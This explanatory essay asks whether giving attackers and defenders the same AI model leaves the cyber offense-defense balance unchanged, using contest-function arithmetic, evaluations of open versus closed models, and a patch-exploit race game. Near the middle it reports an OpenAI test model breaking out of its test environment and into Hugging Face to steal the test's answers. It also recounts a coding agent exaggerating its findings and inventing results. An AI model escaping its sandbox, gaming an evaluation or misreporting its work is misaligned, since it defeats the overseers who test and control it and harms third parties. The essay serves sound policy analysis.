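# Does giving attackers and defenders the same AI model leave the balance between them unchanged?

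## What the question means

AI models can find flaws in software, write programs that exploit those flaws, and write fixes for them. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers can use such a model, and so can the hospital. When attackers and defenders can use the same model, they have symmetric access to it, even if they differ in other ways. Symmetric access might improve both sides by the same amount and leave the contest between them unchanged. Whether it does is a question about the offense-defense balance, a concept that scholars of war developed long before anyone applied it to computers.

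### The offense-defense balance

Informally, the balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with how easy it is to defend, for a given kind of conflict and given investments. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the term to strategic and military studies, and Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, define it in the way that best suits AI. They start from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who in 1978 described the relative ease of offense and defense both by how much each side's spending achieves against the other's and by how much a side gains from moving first. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann argued in 1998 that the gain from moving first is a separate matter. They preferred to define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.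 If an attacker needs a $3 million army to beat a defender's $1 million army, the balance is three to one.

That works for conquest, which more or less happens or doesn't. It works less well for a fraudster who sends ten thousand emails and hopes for thirty replies. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore use a contest function, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success from what each side invests:

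E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S is whatever measure of success fits the conflict, such as territory taken or computers entered. They derive two measures of the balance from it. Ratio-for-success is the ratio of investments at which the attacker can expect some chosen degree of success. Success-from-a-ratio turns this around: hold the ratio fixed, and see how well the attacker does. If the defender invests R times as much as the attacker, the measure is

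F_R(D) = F(D/R, D)

When R = 1, the two sides invest equally. A measure of success based on the ratio of their investments is the natural one for symmetric access, because giving both sides a better tool is much like raising both investments, A and D, together.

The attacker's success can change when A and D rise together. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with a defender who builds a wall along a border. Suppose the border is ten miles long, a mile of wall costs $1 million, and each side has $5 million. The defender can wall off only half the border, and the attacker walks through the gap. If each side has $10 million instead, the defender can complete the wall and leave no gap, even though the ratio of the two budgets is still one to one. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula for software flaws, growth on both sides favors the attacker at first and the defender later.

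It also matters whether investment is measured in resources such as dollars, in capabilities such as armored divisions, or in the welfare each side gives up by spending. If it is measured in dollars, a new AI model changes the function F itself, because a dollar now buys more searching for flaws. If it is measured in capability, F stays the same and both sides' investments increase. Garfinkel and Dafoe measure it in capability when they discuss automated tools for finding flaws. This is convenient, but the ratio between the two sides' investments stays fixed only if the tool multiplies both sides' capability by the same factor, and whether it does is a large part of what people disagree about.

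### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Much of the evidence concerns software, which has its own vocabulary. An invented case covers most of it.

Suppose a company sells clinics a program that lets patients read their test results online. The web address of each result includes its number. The program checks that a visitor has logged in but not that the result belongs to them, so anyone with an account can change the number and read a stranger's results. The missing check is a vulnerability, or "flaw" for short, because it lets someone make the software do what its owner does not want.

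On March 3 a thief notices the flaw. He writes a short script that logs in, steps through the numbers and saves every page. The script is an exploit, meaning a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. Turning his knowledge of the flaw into an exploit takes him an afternoon, but for some flaws this step takes far longer. The company doesn't know about the flaw, so it is a zero-day, which is a vulnerability that an attacker knows about and the defender has not yet found or fixed.

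On April 10 a technician at one of the clinics reports the problem. The company's programmers add the missing check, and on May 1 they publish the fix, called a patch, with a note on what it corrects. The patch protects only the clinics that install it. One clinic installs it that evening. Another waits until June 12, because its technician comes in once a month and wants to be sure the new version won't break the billing. The six weeks between the patch's release and its installation are the second clinic's patch gap. During that time the flaw is public, and the thief's script still works there as it did in March.

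People use "zero-day" to mean different things, which can confuse comparisons. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *zero day attack* as one that exploits a "previously unknown" vulnerability, but doesn't specify who didn't know about it. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, a center that coordinates the handling of software flaws, distinguishes three definitions: an exploit released before the vendor knows of the flaw, before a fix exists, or before the public knows of the flaw. If the thief had first released his script on April 20, it would have met the second and third definitions but not the first. For comparing attackers with defenders, the important distinction is whether the defender has had the knowledge and means to fix the flaw.

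An AI model could spot the missing check, write the thief's script or write the company's patch. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) gives automated penetration testing as an example of an ability that serves both sides. This is software that attacks a system to find its weak points. The findings show the owner what to repair and an intruder how to get in.

### What "the same tool" can mean

"Both sides have the same tool" can mean that they have the same model, that they get the same performance out of it, or that it helps them equally. People can easily start with the first claim and end up asserting the last.

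An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. A model has open weights if its developer publishes those numbers, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), stresses that such a release is irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies. Users can remove the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests, and attackers can run it on their own machines, where no one is watching. Open weights are therefore the clearest case of symmetric access. A company that keeps its weights private can still sell the model's answers to anyone, but it can also monitor its customers and turn some away. Open-weight models have tended to trail the leading closed ones, so access to the best models is often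 less equal than access to open ones.

Two people with identical model weights can still have very different capability in use, most obviously because one may have more computing power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, varied how many tokens, or short fragments of text, a model could read and write while working on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of cybersecurity task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with 80% reliability. For frontier models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. One of the institute's simulated attacks, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

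The institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, without requiring particular technical sophistication from the operator. So a well-funded gang and a village school can download the same model and get quite different capabilities from it. The gap may grow, because AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing power than older ones do. Extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit, but on a healthcare benchmark every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

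Private information also matters. The company in the clinic story has its program's source code, the human-readable text that programmers write, while the thief may see only the finished website. Bengio and colleagues note that results from tests in which models analyze source code do not reliably apply to attackers who lack the code. Defenders largely lose this advantage with open-source software, because anyone can read its code.

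Attackers and defenders also differ in what they have permission to do. An owner may search its own systems openly and for as long as it likes. When AISI engineers pointed several frontier models at their own platform in 2026, every model found something worth patching. One problem was a misconfiguration that an attacker could exploit only by chaining five independent steps, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. An intruder would have had to run the same search from outside without setting off alarms. But needing permission can also slow defenders down. A hospital may need approval before it lets an AI tool touch a live system, while a thief doesn't seek approval. The two sides also differ in skilled staff, who are needed to judge whether a reported flaw is real and what to do about it.

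Even if both sides have the same weights, computing power, information, permissions and staff, they may not benefit equally, because they have different jobs. The thief needs one flaw that works, while the company has to find the flaw, fix it without breaking anything, and get the fix onto other people's machines. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a 2025 analysis by Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to leave "a larger number of more complex products to defend" and perhaps to speed up the discovery of flaws. Lohn also thinks AI may help defenders design less vulnerable systems. These effects shift the balance in different directions, and equal access does not ensure that they cancel out.

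Researchers can test for equal benefit by holding everything else constant. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) did this in attack/defense contests, in which players try to break into opponents' systems while keeping their own running. AI agents attacked and defended the same targets at the same time, under identical conditions. When a defense counted only if it also kept the service available, the rates of successful defense and successful entry did not differ by a statistically significant amount. This is evidence against a large built-in advantage for attackers, at least in that setting. It is weaker evidence that the benefits are equal, since a study can fail to detect a difference that exists. The design also left out the slow installation of patches, which *Cybersecurity AI* acknowledges as a friction in real organizations.

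### Success rate and total harm

"Better for attackers" is also ambiguous. It could mean that each attempt is more likely to succeed or that attackers do more damage in total, and either can be true without the other.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the expected yearly damage from a type of attack by multiplying four factors:

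number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

"Efficacy uplift" is a rise in the probability that an attack succeeds, and "volume uplift" is a rise in the number of attacks. Suppose 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year and 2% of the attempts succeed, for 20 successful attacks. If AI raises the number of attempts tenfold and the success rate stays the same, there are 200. If defenders then use the same model to halve the success rate to 1%, there are still 100, five times as many as before AI. The balance per attempt has shifted toward defenders, but they are much worse off overall, assuming each successful attack does the same damage.

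A formula that calculates success, S, from a ratio can handle either outcome, because S can stand for a success rate or for dollars lost. Whoever uses the formula has to specify which. Reports that defenses are holding up better than ever and reports of record losses may both be right, because success rates and losses are different measures.

Murray and colleagues modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and found that AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of them. No single factor drove the increase in all seven. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because an attacker who strikes more often is more likely to get caught and needs more infrastructure. Total attacks could still rise sharply, because the number of attackers can also grow. The figures are uncertain because most of them come from language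 models standing in for human experts, and the team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also cover only attackers' use of AI, while symmetric access would give defenders the same model.

### The answers on offer

Some people think the effects cancel, because the same model strengthens both sides and so any earlier advantage remains. Others think attackers gain more, because they can fail many times, need to succeed only once, and can use the flaws they find without waiting for anyone to install a patch. A third group thinks defenders gain more once the model is good enough for them to find and fix nearly all the flaws an attacker might use.

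Bengio and colleagues write that whether attackers or defenders will benefit more "remains uncertain". Their evidence ends in December 2025, and they knew of no AI system that had carried out a real cyberattack from start to finish on its own. AI has since become much better at attacking. In 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's simulated attacks, "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and the harder "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. By December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. However, AISI's simulated networks were small, and the model started with a foothold inside them. They were also undefended, so no defender was using Mythos Preview to stop the attacks.

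## The case that equal access cancels out, or favors whoever has more resources

In July 2024, Meta released a new generation of its Llama language models with open weights, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter defending the decision. He argued that as long as everyone has access to similar generations of models, institutions with more compute "will be able to check bad actors with less compute". TIME reported that he expected companies and governments with a lot of computing power to use their own AI to police "less sophisticated actors" who misuse open models.

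On this account, a model that everybody has gives nobody an edge, so other advantages decide who wins. Zuckerberg is confident that law-abiding institutions have more of these other advantages.

Zuckerberg developed the argument in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, even with a bad case. If everyone had one, he thinks courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side often can't match the other's skill or money. He applies the same reasoning to computers. One person with a "cybersecurity superintelligence" could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, people would use it to harden and update their systems. He compares dealing with misuse to policing. People in a free society can own tools that can do harm, but the police and the army have more weapons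 and better intelligence. Similarly, defenders with more compute would get "significantly more intelligence from the same models", and sometimes they would have better models too.

Zuckerberg also claims that systems would become more secure than they are now, which is a stronger claim than that equal access cancels out. He points to open-source software, which he considers more secure because more people can find its flaws, and he expects AI to eventually make most code verifiably secure. He adds that wide access is how the "long tail of systems" gets protected, meaning the many small ones that no specialist looks after.

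Zuckerberg's examples of the lawyers and the police are hard to reconcile. Superintelligent lawyers make courts fairer by narrowing the gap between rich and poor litigants, but the police can check criminals only if they stay far ahead of them. A shared model that makes up for a lack of skill would help an amateur criminal against a bank as well as a tenant against a landlord. Both examples can hold only if AI evens out skill while compute still matters a lot. AISI found that models get much further into an attack with a larger token budget, which gives this some support.

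He also does not rely on equal access alone in the near term. He proposes that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can start repairing critical systems before attackers have the same models.

### The arithmetic

Economists often model lawsuits, lobbying and wars with a contest function in which only the ratio of the two sides' investments matters. It is usually called a Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock:

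attacker's chance = A^m / (A^m + D^m)

A and D are again the two sides' investments, here measured as capability. The exponent m determines how much an advantage in capability raises a side's chance of winning. An attacker who invests twice as much as the defender wins two times in three if m = 1, and four times in five if m = 2.

Now give both sides a model that multiplies their capability by k:

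(kA)^m / ((kA)^m + (kD)^m) = k^m A^m / (k^m (A^m + D^m)) = A^m / (A^m + D^m)

The k's cancel, whatever k and m are. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, success-from-a-ratio is the same at every level of investment. Here are some numbers for m = 1 and a defender who starts with ten times the attacker's capability:

| Who gets a fourfold boost | A | D | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 10 | 9% |
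| Both sides | 4 | 40 | 9% |
| Only the attacker | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| Only the defender | 1 | 40 | 2% |

The weak attacker stays weak when both sides get the boost, as Zuckerberg predicts, but its chance of success more than triples when only the attacker gets it. This is the best argument for equal access over exclusive access, because anyone who expects attackers to get a powerful model anyway should want defenders to have it too.

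But the attacker does worst when only the defender has the model. So someone who accepts the formula should still prefer to restrict the model if that would keep it from attackers and let defenders use it. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that restriction wouldn't achieve this, because China is good at espionage and most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop it from stealing model weights. He wrote that if all models were closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have them, while small businesses and universities went without. Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can steal the technology, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free".

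### What the proof assumes

The algebra is right, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject an assumption.

The most obvious assumption behind the claim that equal access cancels out is that the model multiplies both sides' capability by the same factor. Suppose instead that it is better at writing exploits than patches, so that it multiplies attack by 3 and defense by 2. In a contest that started even, the attacker's chance of winning rises from 50% to 3/(3 + 2), or 60%. A defender who started with ten times the attacker's capability is still far ahead, but the attacker's chance rises from 9% to 13%. If the two factors were reversed, the attacker's chance in the even contest would fall to 40%.

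The proof also assumes that both sides have the same exponent. If attack has an exponent of 1 and defense has an exponent of 0.5, a defender needs four times the capability to get twice the effect. Defense might have the smaller exponent because a defender's discoveries have to pass through more steps before they protect anybody. The contest is even when A = D = 1, but if both sides become four times as capable, the attacker's chance rises to 4/(4 + √4), or 67%. A hundredfold increase would raise it to 91%. The same model can therefore shift the balance a long way even when it increases both sides' capability equally. If the exponents were swapped, the fourfold increase would lower the attacker's chance to 33%.

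The argument also assumes that a model multiplies each side's capability. A model that can do a whole job by itself may be more like an extra employee, who adds about the same amount to a small team as to a large one. If it adds 10 units to each side, the attacker goes from 1 to 11 and the defender from 10 to 20, and the attacker's chance of success rises from 9% to 35%. Zuckerberg wants this kind of leveling in court. It would help the weaker side, whether that is a village school defending itself against a professional gang or a teenager attacking a bank.

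Finally, the formula ignores how many flaws there are and which ones each side finds. A commenter, Marcel D, described a simulation in which attackers and defenders search a grid for a fixed number of flaws. On a tiny grid both sides find every flaw, so the outcome depends only on who finds each one first, and multiplying both budgets by the same amount changes nothing. On a huge grid the defender almost never checks the squares that the attacker checks, so the same multiplication helps the attacker. He warned that the model was very simple and might have bugs, but the logic doesn't depend on his code. Equal growth is neutral only when both sides are working on the same thing, as two lawyers do when they argue the same case.

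### The historical record

*The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023), the essay Marcel D was commenting on, defends the neutral view with history. Tabarrok points out that the cost of computing has fallen by a factor of ten million since the 1970s. Cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor taken over the world, though people in the 1970s would probably have predicted disaster if told that a lone criminal would one day have more computing power than IBM had ever produced. US military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, roughly in line with the economy and the growing share of it that is online. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell by a factor of a million, with no noticeable change in biological attacks. War deaths per capita show almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, although soldiers went from swords and horses to tanks and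 airstrikes.

Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers are also defenders. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers need good security of their own. If everyone has to both attack and defend, a technology that makes one easier may not change who has power over whom. He concludes that the burden of proof is on anyone who expects AI to be different.

*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. The balance normally describes two opponents and a piece of territory, so no single worldwide figure can capture it. Deaths may even rise when defense is strong, because wars can drag on, as the First World War did. The reply suggests looking at territory instead, where the record looks more like a history of successful conquest. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's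 land, while the four strongest groups of 100,000 years ago surely controlled less than 1%.

The reply adds that a temporary advantage can be enough, since a conquered people gains little if the conqueror later runs into difficulties. The essay is mainly about whether a hostile AI could overpower humanity, but the point also applies to ordinary crime. For example, better defenses won't restore patient records that a hospital has already lost.

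Another reader, Ben Stewart, named technologies that military historians credit with shifting the balance. Castles favored defenders until cannons could knock them down, and machine guns and barbed wire later favored defenders again. Stewart agreed that such shifts may not change how often countries fight. Wei Dai, also a reader, pointed out that someone who wants to destroy the world with a bioweapon isn't also a defender. Tabarrok's explanation has a similar problem with everyday computer crime. A ransomware gang has to hide its own servers, but it doesn't have to keep hospital wards open, as some of its victims do.

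The record on computers is more relevant here than the record on war, because cheap computing did reach both sides, but it is still thin evidence for neutrality. Governments keep most of their offensive operations secret, and damage can stay level after a shift toward attackers if defenders offset it by spending more. For example, the model that multiplies attack by 3 and defense by 2 tilts an even contest toward attackers. If defenders then increase their investment by half, the contest is even again, at 3/(3 + 3), and a historian who counted only successful attacks would see no change. The history does support the claim that people adapt, given time. A commenter, johnburidan, accepted that there is an equilibrium in the long run but asked how long it takes to reach and "what mischief is caused in the meantime".

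### More resources, but more to protect

The claim that well-resourced defenders will prevail also depends on how many systems they have to protect. In the table, all ten of the defender's units count against the attacker's one. If the defender has to divide those ten units evenly among 20 systems, each system gets half a unit. An attacker who puts one unit into a single system then has a 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%, chance of success. Multiplying both sides' units by four still doesn't change the odds, so the attacker is still likely to win despite having fewer resources.

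Whether defenders have to divide their resources depends on what their tools cost to run. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, starts from the view that AI tends to help defenders even if attackers have it too. Software can watch a large network day and night and respond as fast as an automated attack. Defenders can also pool their data, which attackers working in secret often can't do. Traditional security software costs almost nothing to run once it's written, so an organization can run it everywhere. In the formula, all ten units then protect each of the 20 systems, and the attacker is back at 9%.

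The most capable AI uses a lot of computing power every time it runs. If its cost rises with the number of systems it protects, defenders may be unable to afford it for all of them, while an attacker needs to pay for only a few. Companies have always had this problem with human experts, since they can't put a skilled analyst on every machine. *Tipping the Scales* argues that AI security could come to resemble human labor in this way. More powerful tools would also keep helping attackers, because complex software has an effectively unlimited number of flaws.

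AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. If a thorough defensive check of one system cost the same, an organization would pay $850,000 to check 10,000 systems, while a gang would pay $850 to attack ten of them. A run with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, so the organization could check everything for about $12,000, but that model got less far in the attack than the Claude models did. Defenders may therefore be able to use a cheaper, weaker model on every system while a rich attacker uses a stronger one on a few.

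*Tipping the Scales* qualifies this argument. The price of a given level of capability had fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, and the argument depends on how much future tools gain from extra computing power. It applies mainly to determined attackers with money, and it is weaker for shared software. If 20 clinics use the same program, its maker can search the code once and send them all the same fixes. Those fixes don't cover passwords, settings and home-made additions, because each clinic has its own.

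Some attackers are already richer than their targets. When Zuckerberg's first letter appeared, Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". Chaudhry expected authoritarian states to use open models for their own ends, and thought AI-powered attacks were far more dangerous for countries with weak institutions and little money. The formula supports his concern. If a state has ten units and a foreign newspaper has one, the state's chance of success is 91%, and giving both the same model doesn't change that.

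### How equal access is in practice

AISI measured how far open models trail the best closed ones by matching each leading open model to the closed model that performed most like it and comparing their release dates. It gave the models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. On the longer simulated attacks, its closest match was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It considers the simulated-attack figure weaker evidence because it used fewer of those tests, and it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it didn't tune them for the tests.

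Later estimates are similar. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a comparison by the research group Epoch AI, found a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that the model could build complete exploits by itself. Anthropic had announced the same ability in Mythos Preview about five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models, but they acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) found that the lag had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published in November, matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June.

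A gap of a few months between models can mean a large difference in ability. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the earlier Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. By December the closed models had improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no route in planted by its designers. With their safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, whereas OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

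So people who can use the best closed models without restrictions have an advantage over everyone else. They may be defenders the developer has vetted or thieves who have stolen the weights. Most defenders don't have unrestricted access, and for them the restrictions can matter more than the lag.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, dealt with an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. To find out what the agent had done, staff had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events that was full of real attack commands. They first sent the material to closed models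 through commercial services, but the providers' safety filters blocked it because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which helped them do in hours what would usually take days, without having to send the stolen credentials outside the company.

The closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune (2026), and the intruder was a combination of OpenAI models that included one the company hadn't released. OpenAI had been testing that model's hacking ability with its safeguards off. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, recounts that it broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. He calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting defenders.

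The Hugging Face case is a good argument against one kind of unequal access. The attacker had a stronger model with no restrictions, while the defenders were paying customers of companies whose models refused to help. An open model months behind the best was good enough to read the logs after the break-in, but that is easier than keeping the intruder out. Meta's essay cites Hugging Face as a company that relied on open models "to patch vulnerabilities". Hugging Face did fix the flaws, but it credits GLM-5.2 only with the forensic analysis. The intruder and the defenders also used different models, so the case doesn't show what happens when both sides use the same one.

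The release of GLM-5.3 comes closer to a test of that. More than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, saw little public evidence that much had changed. He wrote that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits to being nervous about it, and he now doubts that "fine" is the right word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry works. The wave doesn't settle the matter either way, because defenders often find and report the flaws that get published, and people were using closed models as well as open ones to search for flaws at the time.

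## The case that the same model helps attackers more

Someone can accept the algebra of the Tullock contest and still expect attackers to gain from equal access. People who expect this think a shared model multiplies attackers' capability by a larger factor than defenders', because attackers can use unreliable output and have fewer steps to finish before their work produces results.

### Techniques that serve both sides

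Some security researchers use the term "equivalence classes" for techniques that serve both attack and defense. Automated penetration testing is one example. Reverse engineering, working out how a program functions without its source code, helps defenders understand malware and attackers understand the defender's product. Intruders can practice against a model that recognizes intrusions. An agent that installs patches on thousands of machines could install malware on them instead.

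It's hard to build a model that is good at security work but useless to criminals. A technique that both sides can use doesn't favor either one by itself, so the argument that attackers gain more depends on what each side still has to do once it has the technique.

### One opening, many attempts

*Tipping the Scales* describes an old structural advantage for attackers, who need to succeed only once, while defenders have to secure a vast number of possible openings. Suppose a company has 100 possible openings and, independently, a 99% chance of closing each one. The chance that it closes all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one stays open.

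That explains why defense is hard, but not who gains from a better tool. If the company's failure rate per opening falls from 1% to 0.1%, its chance of leaving none open rises to 90%. Attackers gain overall only if their searching improves enough to outweigh that gain.

Getting in is also often only the start of an attack. AISI's simulated network "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, and in a real network a defender might stop the intruder by noticing any one of them. If the defender had a 5% chance of noticing each step, the intruder would get through all 32 unseen only 19% of the time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that AI-run attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect. The saying that attackers need to succeed only once fits the theft of the clinics' test results, which took one flaw, better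 than it fits a long intrusion.

A stronger argument is that attackers can tolerate failure more easily than defenders can. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which, it concluded, a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against about thirty organizations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check them. Only a small number of the intrusion attempts succeeded, but that may be enough for a spy.

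As models improve, they may become useful to attackers before defenders can rely on them. An attacker whose model succeeds one time in ten has a 96% chance of getting into at least one of thirty similar targets, if the attempts are independent. A hospital can't use a model that writes correct patches one time in ten unless somebody tests every patch, because a bad patch can take down the system it was meant to protect. A model that raises too many false alarms or misses a real attack is also a problem for defenders.

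However, each failed attempt gives the target a chance to notice the attack. Anthropic also caught the espionage campaign partway through, but no provider would have been watching if the attackers had used an open-weight model.

Some people also make the weaker argument that AI favors attackers because it replaces labor and lets them attack at scale. It is weaker because defenders are short of labor too. According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), AI may let defenders work with more speed, scale and consistency than people could manage alone.

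### Repair takes longer than attack

A defender who finds a flaw still has to write a patch, test it, resolve conflicts with other software and wait for it to reach users. Some old systems never get the patch. Attackers can read the published patch, work out what it fixes and attack the machines that don't have it yet.

Secrecy has traditionally given defenders some time to fix flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker in private, and the maker has about 90 days to publish a patch before the researcher goes public. This protects people only if attackers don't find the same flaw in the meantime, and if they need a while to turn the patch into an exploit. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that AI makes both conditions less likely to hold. Anyone with the same model may find the reported flaw with little effort, and the time from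 patch to exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours. On this view, equal access takes away an advantage that defenders had.

### What experts expected

In a 2025 survey, AI and security experts rated who would benefit more from AI, on a scale from 0 (only attackers) to 100 (only defenders), with 50 meaning equal benefit. The average rating was 34.2 for the next two years, 43.6 for five years and 49.8 for ten.

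On a scale from 0% at parity to 100% at a total advantage for attackers, those averages put the attackers' advantage at about 32% within two years, 13% within five and less than 1% within ten. The two-year figure, for example, is (50 − 34.2)/50, where 50 is parity and 34.2 is the average answer. These percentages don't measure a rise in attacks or the share of experts who expect attackers to win.

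The experts disagreed widely. The standard deviation was 25 points for the two-year question and 26 points for the ten-year question. Even on the two-year question, about 29% of respondents expected defenders to benefit more. Given this spread, the ten-year average is close to 50 more because answers on either side of parity offset each other than because respondents expected parity.

On a five-point scale, they rated AI's effect at the time as 3.2 for helping attacks on computer systems and 2.7 for helping to defend them. The gap was much larger for attacks on people, such as impersonation and fraud, where they gave AI 3.7 for helping attackers and 2.4 for helping defenders. Of all the steps in defending a system, they expected AI to help least with deploying fixes.

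The survey is only indirect evidence about equal access, because its questions were about AI in general. Some experts expected the gap to narrow partly because defenders would get new models early, which is unequal access. The answers also predate Mythos Preview.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, got similarly mixed answers. In IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 57% of respondents to the cybersecurity questions expected AI to tilt the balance toward attackers in the near term, while 88% expected significant or transformational gains for defense. Both can be true, because defenders can improve a lot while attackers improve more. But IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* puts the number of respondents at 42, so the 57% is about 24 people.

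### A race between a patch and an exploit

Landolt and colleagues model the argument about slow repair as a game they can solve. A defender and an attacker race over up to three flaws for 48 one-week rounds, and each side can take one action per round.

The defender has to detect a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Shipping always succeeds, but the patch reaches only another 11% of systems each week, so it takes about nine weeks to reach them all. The attacker has to detect the flaw and build an exploit. The attacker can also skip detection by waiting for the patch, comparing the old and new versions of the software, and deriving an exploit from the changes.

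Once the exploit works, the attacker can use it every week. Each use does one unit of damage if nobody has installed the patch, half a unit if half the systems have it, and so on.

The game represents an AI model's ability as a set of probabilities, one for each kind of action. If a model has a 25% chance of producing a working patch each week, the defender waits four weeks on average, because the average wait is one divided by the probability.

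A third player, the AI company, moves first by deciding who gets its new model and when. It has three options:

- **Public release** gives the new model to both sides at once.
- **Pre-release** gives it to the defender immediately, while the attacker stays on the previous model for a set number of weeks.
- **Embargo** keeps both sides on the previous model throughout.

To find out how good each option is, Landolt and colleagues work backward from the end. Take an attacker who knows about a flaw, has a 26% chance per week of building an exploit, and faces no patch. With one week left, building an exploit is pointless because there is no time to use it, so the expected damage is 0. With two weeks left, there is a 26% chance of success and one week to use the exploit, so the expected damage is 0.26. With three weeks left, success brings two weeks of damage, and failure leaves the attacker in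 the two-week situation:

0.26 × 2 + 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.71

The full calculation does this for every possible combination of progress on both sides. The two sides move at the same time and have opposite goals, so in each situation the defender chooses the action, or random mixture of actions, that minimizes the damage from the attacker's best response. Working backward to the first week gives the expected result of the whole game. The researchers then solve the game for every length of pre-release, subtract a penalty for each week the company holds the model back, and compare the results to find the best length.

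### What happens when both sides get a better model

The game needs probabilities for real AI models, and Landolt and colleagues estimated them for five. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the weekly chance of success is 0.07 for detecting a flaw, 0.04 for building an exploit, 0.09 for writing a patch and 0.12 for testing it. Adding the average waits, plus one week to ship, gives:

exploit: 1/0.07 + 1/0.04 = 39.3 weeks

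shipped patch: 1/0.07 + 1/0.09 + 1/0.12 + 1 = 34.7 weeks

Landolt and colleagues don't publish these totals, but the same calculation works for each of their five models. The calculation covers one flaw and leaves out the shortcut an attacker can get from the patch.

| Model that both sides use | Weeks to an exploit | Weeks to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 23 | 21 |
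| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 |
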